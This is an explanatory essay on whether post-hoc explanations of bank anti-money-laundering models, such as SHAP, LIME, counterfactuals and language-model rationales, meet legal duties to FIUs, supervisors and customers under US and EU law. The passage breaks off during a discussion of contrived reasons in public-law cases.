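# Post-hoc explanations of model decisions and legal accountability: the case of anti-money-laundering monitoring

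## How banks look for money laundering, and the ways a model's output can be explained

Money laundering is passing criminal proceeds through legitimate channels to hide where the money came from. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) cites a United Nations estimate that it amounts to 2.1 to 4 per cent of the world economy. Banks do much of the work of detecting it. Under the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standard, a bank must know who its customers are, monitor what they do and report suspicious behaviour.

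Banks have long done part of this monitoring by computer, and some of it now runs on statistical models that no person can follow from input to output. The bank must still account for the results to the financial intelligence unit (FIU), the public body that receives and analyses reports of suspicion; to its supervisor, the public authority that examines its controls and can sanction it; and at times to a court. It often has a post-hoc explanation to offer, which is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure or text produces afterwards, without reading it directly from the model. An explanation duty is a legal or supervisory obligation to tell someone why a decision came about or how a model produces its outputs. How far a post-hoc explanation can fulfil such a duty depends a good deal on where in its process the bank uses the model.

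### From a payment to a report

US bank examiners work from a public manual, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, published by the FFIEC, the council in which the federal banking regulators agree on examination practice. BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US statute against money laundering. The process in the manual starts with records of deposits, withdrawals and transfers, along with what the bank knows about the customer. A monitoring system checks this information and raises alerts. An alert means only that someone should review a customer or a payment. Alerts can also come from people, as when a teller notices something odd or a subpoena arrives.

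An analyst then triages the alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists three possible results: the activity has an innocent explanation, it needs continued monitoring, or it calls for opening a case. In a case, an investigator reviews the account history, the customer file and outside sources such as news searches, then recommends whether to report the activity. One person or a committee makes the final decision. FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank's decision process works, and to review individual decisions mainly as a test of that process.

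If the bank decides to report, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which some countries call a suspicious transaction report. The core of a SAR is a prose narrative of what happened and why it looked suspicious. In the United States, the bank sends it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the country's FIU. SARs are confidential, and anyone at the bank who lets the customer know about one commits the offence of tipping-off.

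A US bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of a review giving it reason to suspect something, or within 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. A software alert alone does not start this deadline. As the FFIEC points out, an inheritance or a house sale can also trigger an alert. Because the suspicion is formed by a person reviewing the file, even a perfect explanation of the model's score could leave out why the bank suspected anyone.

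Most alerts are false positives. Jensen and Iosifidis report that the share can exceed 98 per cent, and analysts' time limits how many alerts can be investigated. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates that, at an assumed mid-range volume of transactions, a rule-based baseline would raise some 533,000 alerts a day. A learned model would raise about 255, enough to occupy 12 to 14 analysts. With half a million alerts, analysts could only sample arbitrarily, which would skew the choice of cases. These volumes are hypothetical, and no bank would keep such a badly tuned rule set in service for long, but a milder form of the sampling problem exists wherever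 there are more alerts than analysts can investigate.

### Rules, trees, graphs and language models

A rule is an if-then statement written by an expert. For example, the FFIEC describes rules that pick out cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000, or $3,000 cash transactions that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. These two rules exist because US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and customers who want to avoid that report split their money into smaller sums, which the law calls structuring. Anyone can see why a rule fired, but *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023) points out that launderers can work out such thresholds and stay beneath them.

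Zhang and colleagues add that rules usually check one feature at a time, whereas money mules, whose accounts receive stolen money and quickly pass it on, stand out only through combinations of features. The FFIEC notes that a rule engine can combine several rules, so this weakness is partly due to how rules are usually written. But it is impractical to write out by hand every telling combination of a few hundred features.

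Tree ensembles find the combinations from data. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the customer that ends in a number. Gradient boosting, the most common method for this sort of tabular data, builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. The sum of many trees is much harder for a person to read than one small tree. OCBC's ensemble uses 280 features, including the ratio of money in to money out over several time windows, and raises an alert at a score of 0.8. Analysts confirmed 89 per cent of its alerts as mules, compared with 61 per cent for the competing rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302.

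That is a large gain, though it comes from one bank and a short deployment. The figure also covers only the cases that analysts reviewed. Because the analysts received the model's explanation with each alert, their confirmation is not an independent check on the model.

Graph networks treat accounts as points and payments as lines between them. They compute a description of each account partly from the descriptions of its neighbours, which lets them detect patterns such as money that spreads through many accounts and gathers again. However, a bank sees only payments that involve its own customers. Jensen and Iosifidis also review an early comparison on 203,769 bitcoin transactions in which a graph network performed worse than a random forest, a simpler method in which many decision trees vote. OCBC takes a middle way by giving its decision trees summary features of the network, such as how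 many of a customer's connections have already appeared in suspicious transaction reports.

Banks mostly use language models after another system has produced a score. At OCBC, a language model turns the numbers behind an alert into a few sentences for the analyst. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes systems that fetch supporting documents for the investigator and draft the SAR.

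Machine learning had not displaced rules by 2025. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), written by a team drawn largely from the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, states that most monitoring systems are rule-based in practice. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) calls the replacement of rules by machine learning "more of an aspiration than a current reality", but notes that banks have begun to deploy AI tools. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes using both, with a conservative rule filter first, a learned model second, and people checking its output.

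### What the models learn from

A tree ensemble or graph network of this kind learns from past customers or transactions that someone has labelled suspicious or clean. Banks have few good labels. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a Norwegian bank's data set with 750 transactions that the bank had reported, 14,932 that it had flagged but dismissed after a brief review, and 1,260 that it had dismissed after a thorough one. At a US institution, 6,113 alarms led to 34 reports.

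Even the 750 are only cases that a bank reported, not confirmed cases of money laundering. Östman and colleagues explain that banks rarely learn of a conviction promptly, if at all, and that investigators dealing with many false alarms may flag a transaction simply out of caution. Such caution can lead to defensive reporting, the filing of reports on weak suspicion to avoid blame for having missed something. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance claims, treats cases as laundering if the insurer denied the claim and filed a SAR; according to public court records, none of them had led to a prosecution for money laundering. OCBC's labels are somewhat more reliable because some come from police seizure orders. But in general, a model trained on reported cases estimates the chance that the bank's staff would report a case, and an explanation that describes the model correctly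 explains that estimate.

The clean labels are probably worse, because "clean" often means that nobody investigated. To get a more realistic mix, OCBC drew extra customers from its unlabelled population and counted them as negatives, but Zhang and colleagues concede that undetected mules bias that group. Even when a bank did investigate and decided not to report, it may have kept little record, since FinCEN tells US banks in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that they need not document a decision not to file.

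Jensen and Iosifidis set out what a bank must assume if it trains a model only on customers its old system flagged. Let x be a customer's features, with y = 1 if the bank should report the customer and s = 1 if the old system flagged them. The bank wants P(y = 1 | x), the chance that a customer with features x should be reported, but its data give P(y = 1 | x, s = 1), the chance among flagged customers only. The two are equal if the flag adds no information about y beyond what x provides. The bank can then score everyone, provided that every type of customer who might deserve a report had some chance of being flagged.

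Fixed rules violate that condition. A rule either always fires for a given set of features or never does, so the bank has no reviewed cases where no rule fires, and the model's scores there are extrapolations. Past errors can also cause new ones. When earlier reports on a customer's connections are inputs to the model, as they are at OCBC, an old suspicion raises the next score whether or not anyone confirmed it.

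### A three-input example

The model below is an invented illustration. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1:

- C is 1 if the customer made cash deposits just under a reporting threshold.
- W is 1 if a wire abroad followed within two days.
- N is 1 if the account is under 90 days old.

The score is 0.05 + 0.15C + 0.10W + 0.10N + 0.40CW, and the bank raises an alert at 0.65 or above. The last term counts only when C and W are both 1.

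| C | W | N | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | yes |

A customer with all three features scores 0.80. Only two of the eight patterns raise an alert, and both contain C and W. Account age changes the score by 0.10 but never affects whether there is an alert.

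The numbers in the example are made up, but the inputs are ordinary. FinCEN's 2025 answers state that cash transactions near the $10,000 threshold do not by themselves require a bank to file, and in the example C alone does not come close to triggering an alert. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) gives a new account held by a non-domestic customer as a combination that people commonly associate with higher risk. The value of such inputs may also change, since PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the US Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and more attention to how long a bank has known a customer.

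### Ways to explain the 0.80

The example is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Such models are usually short rule lists or additive scores. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, distinguishes interpretability, the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings, from explainability, the extent to which someone can explain its output. Under these definitions, an interpretable model is always explainable. (NIST, the US standards institute, uses the two words nearly the other way round.) With a model like OCBC's, the bank has to fall back on post-hoc explanations, which can be local, about one output, or global, about the model's overall behaviour.

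A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. The most common method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which OCBC computes for the customers its model flags. For the output of 0.80, SHAP would give C, W and N each a number, and it needs some way to divide up the 0.40 that C and W produce only together.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either everywhere (a global surrogate) or only around one case (a local surrogate). The best-known local method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of the case, runs them through the complex model and fits a simple model to the results. In the example, "alert if C and W" is a global surrogate that reproduces all eight decisions, although it does not distinguish 0.70 from 0.80.

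A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The customer would have scored 0.30 without the wire transfer abroad and 0.25 without the cash deposits. Either change would have prevented the alert, so there are two equally small counterfactuals and no obvious reason to prefer one. An older account would have made no difference.

A rationale is a prose explanation that a language model writes for its own decision or another model's. In this example, it might read, "The customer opened an account recently, paid in cash in amounts just below the threshold and promptly sent money abroad, a pattern typical of laundering." Every fact in that sentence is correct, and an investigator would probably accept it, but it puts the new account first even though that had no effect on whether the alert went off. Plausibility, meaning that a reader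 finds the rationale convincing, is separate from faithfulness, meaning that the rationale correctly describes what made the model produce its output. Anyone can check faithfulness here because the model has three inputs and a one-line formula, but an analyst reading an explanation of a large ensemble of trees with 280 features cannot.

The bank could put any of these explanations in the file: the formula, three attribution numbers, a two-condition rule, a sentence about the missing wire, or a paragraph of prose. An analyst deciding whether to open a case, an FIU officer reading the SAR, an examiner testing the bank's controls and a judge hearing a customer's complaint may each want something different from the file. So which explanation of the 0.80 is adequate may depend on whom the bank is accountable to, and for what.

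## What financial intelligence units, supervisors and data protection law require

Suppose an investigator reviews the customer who scored 0.80 and concludes that the cash deposits and the wire look like laundering, so the bank files a report. The bank may then have to account to three parties, with a different kind of statement for each.

| Who can ask | What the statement is about | What must be true |
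|---|---|---|
| The FIU | The customer's conduct | These transactions happened, and the bank suspects crime because of them |
| The supervisor | The monitoring system | The system works in this way, and these tests show how well |
| The customer, or an authority checking on the customer's behalf | One decision about the customer | The bank used this information, in this way, to reach the decision |

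A post-hoc explanation is a statement about a model. It can be directly relevant to the bank's obligations to the supervisor and the customer, but it can at most point an investigator towards the facts the FIU needs.

### The facts behind a suspicion

Section 1020.320 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (2011), sets the US test for reporting. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer arranged the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer. On the third ground, the bank must report only if it has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation for the transaction.

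"Explanation" here means an innocent reason for what the customer did. Paying a child's university fees abroad may explain a wire, but no feature attribution contains that reason. SHAP would give the wire the same number for a parent paying fees as for a launderer with the same three inputs.

The words "has reason to suspect" make the test partly objective. A bank can break the rule even if nobody there formed a suspicion, provided the facts it held would have made a reasonable banker suspicious. A clear explanation attached to an alert could therefore count against a bank that closed the alert unread, because it would show what information the bank had.

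FinCEN asks banks to explain in the narrative of a suspicious activity report who did what, when, where and how, and why the bank finds it suspicious. For the customer scored 0.80, the narrative would give the dates and amounts of the deposits, name the recipient of the wire, and compare this activity with what the customer had told the bank about their income. The score adds very little, because it reflects the bank's tendency to report customers like this one, which an FIU cannot investigate.

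So faithfulness matters less to this duty than the accuracy of the facts reported. If the bank's attribution method wrongly names the account's age as the main reason for the alert, the investigator can still look into the new account, find the deposits and the wire, and write an accurate report. If a language model correctly describes what drove the score but misidentifies the recipient of the wire, the bank sends the FIU false information unless someone corrects the draft. An unfaithful explanation does its damage earlier in the process, when it leads an investigator to the wrong part of the file and the case closes without a report.

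A US bank must keep a copy of each SAR and its supporting documentation for five years and give them to FinCEN, law enforcement or its supervisor on request. An attribution chart would arguably count as supporting documentation if the investigator relied on it, but probably not if nobody opened it.

Banks in the European Union currently report suspicions under national laws that implement a 2015 directive. From 10 July 2027, Regulation 2024/1624 will apply directly to banks in every member state. Its test, set out in the European Union's *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions* (2024), is close to the American one. A bank must report, whatever the amount, when it "knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" that funds or activities are the proceeds of crime. The suspicion must rest on matters such as the customer's characteristics, the size and pattern of the transactions, the links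 between them, and how well they fit what the bank knows about the customer. A model's score is not among the examples, although the article also allows for any other circumstance known to the bank.

A bank must also answer the FIU's requests for information, including transaction records. In July 2026, AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, opened a consultation on a draft common format for both suspicion reports and transaction records (Regulation Tomorrow, *AMLA consults on draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions*, 2026).

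The EU will require banks to document every assessment of a possibly suspicious transaction, including the information considered and the result, even when they decide not to report it. FinCEN does not require a record of decisions not to report. If a European investigator dismisses an alert after reading a SHAP chart, the chart is presumably part of the information considered and belongs in the file, and an examiner could later question its accuracy. For dismissed alerts, the faithfulness of the explanation may therefore matter more in Europe than in the United States.

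Under the European Union's *Article 72 Disclosure to FIU* (2024), a bank that reports in good faith is not liable even if it was "not precisely aware" of the underlying criminal activity. But Directive 2024/1640, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires member states to ensure that FIUs give supervisors information on the quality and quantity of the reports that banks submit. A supervisor may therefore first learn about a badly tuned model from the FIU that received its output.

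### How the system works and how the bank tested it

US law requires a bank to run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls and independent testing, and examiners judge whether the programme is adequate. How the bank should manage the statistical models in that programme has been set out in guidance on model risk management, which covers documenting, testing, monitoring and limiting the use of models. The main guidance for fifteen years was a text issued in 2011, and in 2021 the agencies added a statement on how it applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

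On 17 April 2026 they replaced both with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance is much looser. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's client memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it no longer calls for a review of each model at least once a year, annual board approval of model policies, or a contingency plan in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable. The 2011 guidance was never formally binding, but it referred often to "supervisory expectations", and banks could not be sure what would happen if they departed from it. The agencies now write that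 "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they reserve the right to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

Supervisors will therefore not act against a US bank under the guidance solely because it cannot explain its monitoring model. They could still act if the bank's programme misses laundering, or if nobody at the bank can show whether it does.

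The agencies also narrowed the term "model", which now means a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic, as well as deterministic rules with no such theory behind their design or use.

Whether the guidance covers the three-input formula may depend on how the weights were chosen, even though the customer would get the same score of 0.80 either way. If an expert chose the weights 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 by judgment, the score is simple arithmetic and falls outside the guidance. If the bank estimated the same weights from past cases, the score rests on a statistical theory and may fall inside, although it is debatable whether a method with three inputs is "complex".

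The 2021 statement had left each bank to decide whether its monitoring system was a model. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, it named only a few simple tools as clearly not models, such as those that flag transactions on a single factor. Most monitoring still runs on rules, so much of it probably now falls outside the definition. This is open to some dispute, because many banks set their rules' thresholds by statistical analysis, and the exclusion covers only rules with no statistical theory behind their "design or use".

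The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies regard them as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a US bank copied OCBC's arrangement, the guidance would cover the tree ensemble but not the language model that writes the sentences the analyst reads.

The guidance contains little about explanation. When a bank validates a model, it checks, among other things, whether the design is conceptually sound. The agencies write that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than studying the theory. SHAP values across many customers would presumably count as an interpretability measure. But since benchmarking is an alternative, a bank could validate its model without computing any explanations.

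The other main test is outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. A bank can do this with a credit model by waiting to see who defaults. But it seldom learns who was laundering money, so it mostly has to compare a monitoring model's outputs with its own analysts' decisions. This probably makes explanations more attractive as evidence in anti-money-laundering than in credit. An examiner who cannot tell whether the alerts were correct can at least check whether the stated reasons make sense. That check can show that the reasons are plausible, but the examiner still would not know whether they are faithful.

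In the guidance, the agencies also generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others, so a monitoring system that meets the guidance's definition of a model should get closer scrutiny than, say, a marketing model. They accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but sound practice is still to develop an understanding of the product and keep monitoring its performance. Methods like LIME are an obvious choice for a bank in this position, and may be its only option, because they need only the ability to run altered cases through the model.

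In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, repeats the plan. The request does not appear to have come out by early December, but on 4 November the OCC released a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). After an executive order, the OCC now uses the term "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence.

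The framework in OCC (2026) is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance omits. It advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a system's failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it than to how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

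Sorting models into risk tiers is sensible in general but fits suspicious activity reports (SARs) badly. A bank might well put a language model that drafts SARs in a low tier because it is a drafting aid. Yet the draft becomes the bank's statement to the authorities about a named person, who will normally never see it and so cannot correct it. If the investigator signs the draft after barely reading it, the model has in effect written the bank's reasons.

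Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, mentions explainability as one of many factors a bank could use to classify risk. The OCC also warns that the opacity of such systems may make outcomes harder to explain, while the bank's legal obligations stay the same. But the framework creates no new requirements, so US supervisors still have no rule that a bank must be able to explain a language model's output.

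A bank with no duty to explain its model under the guidance may still have to answer an examiner who wants to know how it works. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

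Model risk guidance in Britain and Canada has a wider scope. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, in force since May 2024, ask larger banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if these are not models. In Canada, a guideline from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions will apply from May 2027 and counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. Both regulators focus mainly on the soundness of banks. The Financial Conduct Authority in Britain and FINTRAC in Canada lead on money laundering, so these documents contain only some of the requirements that banks there must meet.

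France's ACPR supervises both soundness and money-laundering controls, and it has gone into the most detail about explanation. Télécom Paris' *The ACPR’s guidelines on explainability* (2020) sets out its four levels:

- Observation, the simplest, is enough for a customer.
- Justification gives reasons for a result. A compliance officer who reviews the model's output needs this or an observation.
- Approximation gives a rough account of how the model works. Internal control officers need this or a justification.
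- Replication reproduces the model's behaviour exactly, and auditors typically need it.

The explanation required depends on the risk as well as the audience. One of the ACPR's examples is a neural network that sends possible matches with a sanctions list to the right level of human review. The ACPR saw little risk in this and did not require reasons for the network's individual decisions.

Replication is the most demanding level, but it does not require anyone to understand the model. An auditor can run the same neural network on the same inputs and get the same scores without learning why any customer scored highly. For this, the bank needs records of the model version, the inputs as they stood on the day, and the code that connects them. A post-hoc explanation such as LIME or a short rule list cannot replace these records, because it imitates the model and will sometimes disagree with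 it, but it can still serve for a justification or an approximation. Télécom Paris points out that the ACPR did not specify what banks should store, and that keeping logs of decisions costs money and may conflict with duties to delete personal data.

Its more serious objection was that the ACPR underestimated how much explanation customers need. A Dutch court had recently recognised a right to understand how a model affects people, even where humans validate its recommendations. Five years later, the EU's highest court asked for considerably more explanation than an "observation".

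### What the customer can ask

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The meaning of this phrase was the main issue in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because she was rated not creditworthy in an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good.

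The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, so one that describes some other procedure fails, however reasonable it sounds. The Court therefore required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had arrived at the score behind the refusal, even if CK had received a different score.

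The explanation must also be short and clear enough for the person to use. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company must still explain the calculation, however complex it is. A bank could not meet this duty by sending a customer the 280 features of a tree ensemble, or by replying that nobody can follow such a model.

The Court suggested one way for a company to explain a complicated model both briefly and faithfully. The Vienna court that had referred the case could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which for the 0.80 customer might read, "Without the wire abroad, your score would have been 0.30 and there would have been no alert."

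That sentence is true of the model, but it leaves out much of the procedure, including that removing the cash deposits would have had the same effect and that account age was an input. The judgment gives no guidance on which counterfactual to choose when there are several. Since the Court wrote only that a national court "could" accept such an explanation, a single counterfactual may not always be enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand both which data the company used and how it used them. The press release is not binding, but a customer who gets one sentence about a wire could cite it to argue that the explanation is inadequate.

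The Vienna court also worried that a company could give a customer a false explanation if she had no way to check it. An expert in the case had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores it had produced by the same calculation in the six months before and after hers. The Court did not adopt this proposal. Customers have a separate right to check that the data about them are correct. If a company says that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a general rule, denied customers access to trade secrets.

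It is less clear how often any of this applies to laundering alerts. The right that CK relied on concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. This would cover a system that closes accounts with no review, but not an alert that a person then reviews properly. An analyst who nearly always agrees with the score falls in between. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. One could make the same argument about a bank's own analysts if they lean heavily on the model.

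The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. But this right applies only to systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which do not include a bank's ordinary monitoring for money laundering.

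Two exceptions in the Act also suggest that a bank's anti-money-laundering monitoring is not high-risk. The Annex III entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. It hardly matters whether laundering counts as fraud, because a monitoring system does not assess creditworthiness. The position would be different for a bank that used its laundering score in lending decisions. Another entry covers certain systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. The Act's recitals exempt FIUs when they carry out administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law. A bank that monitors its customers because the law requires it is not an FIU, and it would be hard to argue that it acts on behalf of law enforcement.

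The dates therefore matter little in practice for this kind of monitoring, but they are easy to confuse. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter, on enforcement and remedies, and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It is arguable whether a right that depends on the high-risk list can have any effect before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

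From July 2027, bank customers will have a right that was written for their situation. Under the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of the anti-money-laundering regulation, a bank may take decisions that result from automated processes or AI on three conditions:

- The systems use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, which includes monitoring of the customer's transactions.
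- There is meaningful human intervention in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer.
- The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" to the FIU.

Whereas CK was entitled to an account of an automated procedure, this right will entitle a bank customer to an explanation of "the decision reached by the obliged entity", meaning the bank. For many of these decisions, a person must have intervened. Suppose the model flags the 0.80 customer because of the cash and the wire, but the reviewer decides to close the account because the customer would not say who received the money. Even a perfect explanation of the score would leave out the reason for the closure. The bank also needs the reviewer's reasons, and it has to record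 them at the time to be sure of them later.

The condition about data may also cause problems. For example, OCBC feeds its model earlier reports on a customer's connections, which come from the bank's reporting duty and not from customer due diligence. On a strict reading, an EU bank could not use such reports in an automated decision of this kind. If it did use them, a faithful feature attribution would be good evidence of that.

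### Secrecy about reports

The exception for reports exists because of the ban on tipping-off. The EU regulation forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has sent or is about to send a report, or that it is assessing or has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act gives customers no right to an explanation that could conflict with the secrecy of SARs.

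In Europe, both rules will apply whenever a bank reports a customer and then closes the account. The customer may ask for an explanation of the closure, but the bank may not mention the report. If the bank normally explains closures to customers it has not reported, it cannot refuse to answer, because the refusal would reveal the report. The safest practice is probably to give every customer an explanation that would read the same whether or not a report exists. Such explanations will tend to be vague, which also disadvantages customers the bank never reported.

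Counterfactuals, the kind of explanation the Court suggested in CK's case, are especially awkward. A launderer who was told "Without the wire within two days of the cash, there would have been no alert" would learn to wait until the third day. An explanation that mentioned the reports on a customer's connections would be worse, since it would reveal reports about other people. The GDPR allows EU and national law to restrict people's rights of access for purposes that include preventing crime, where the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

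When the customer cannot see the explanation, someone else may have to check it. The 2015 directive already noted that a person whose access the law restricts can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank is processing their data lawfully. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which the company shows protected material with an authority or a court, would suit this well, provided that the secrecy rules let the authority see the file. The bank would then have to produce different material, because a customer needs a short, readable explanation and usually has to take it on trust, while an authority can test it. The authority can ask for the model, the customer's data and the explanation, change the inputs that the explanation names, and see whether the score moves as the bank said it would.

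## Reasons that led to a decision and justifications found afterwards

Suppose the cash deposits and the wire look like laundering to an investigator, so she reports the customer who scored 0.80. A week later, a colleague rereads the file and discovers that the customer's stated employer does not exist. The deposits and the wire were the investigator's reason, which is what led her to report the customer. The fake employer is a justification, a fact that supports the decision whether or not anyone had it in mind. It may be better evidence, but it played no part in the bank's decision to file.

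A stated reason is a claim about what led to a decision, so it can be false even if the decision was right. A justification depends only on the facts and the rules, so a bank can find one years later. A faithful explanation of a model's score describes whatever in the model's inputs and weights produced it, which is the counterpart of a reason. If a language model listed several real warning signs that had no effect on the score, its explanation would be unfaithful but might be an excellent justification.

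### Late and contrived reasons in public law

Courts have dealt with this gap most often in cases about government bodies. In the late 1930s, the managers of an American utility holding company bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC found no dishonesty, but it refused to let the managers exchange these shares for stock in the new company as other shareholders could. It said it was only applying principles that courts had set for people in positions of trust.

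In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the majority of the US Supreme Court found that the case law did not contain the principle the SEC had relied on for its strict rule against the managers. The SEC argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the rule anyway. The Court rejected this argument because the SEC had not based its order on that experience, and an agency's order must be judged on the grounds on which the agency made it. The SEC then reconsidered and refused the managers' request again, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new order in a second case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp*.

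Congress had given this judgment to the SEC, so a court could not make it on the SEC's behalf. Appeal courts, however, uphold correct results that lower courts reached for the wrong reason, because the appeal courts could have worked out the right reason themselves. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. So American law has no general rule against justifications found afterwards.

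The US Supreme Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), after the department tried to end DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the country as children. Nine months after the original decision, a new secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo with further reasons. Under the ruling, an agency in this position can either explain its original reasoning more fully or take a new decision for new reasons. Nielsen had chosen not to take a new decision, but her reasons had little to do with the original ones, so the Court treated them as mostly "post hoc rationalization".

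The vote was five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). LexisNexis (2020) summarises the dissent of Justice Kavanaugh, who thought the memo only amplified the first set of reasons. It can evidently be hard to tell whether a later document amplifies the original reasons or replaces them, even when both documents are available.

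"Post hoc" therefore has a narrower meaning in these cases than in machine learning, where even a correct SHAP value is post hoc. The justices objected to new reasons but would have accepted a later explanation of the original ones.

English courts make a similar distinction. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council had refused to house a man who said that harassment had driven his family from their home in Greece. The council's letter said it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. An officer later told the court that he had accepted the man's account but thought the family could reasonably have stayed. The judges did not let the council replace the first reason with the second. Later evidence may clarify written reasons and, in exceptional cases, correct or add to them, but may not replace them.

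A reason can also be false from the start. In 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce announced that the next census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had begun working towards the question about a week after taking office, and there was no sign that he had the Act in mind. His policy director did not know why the Secretary wanted the question, but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Staff tried to get two other offices to request the data before the Secretary himself approached the Attorney General.

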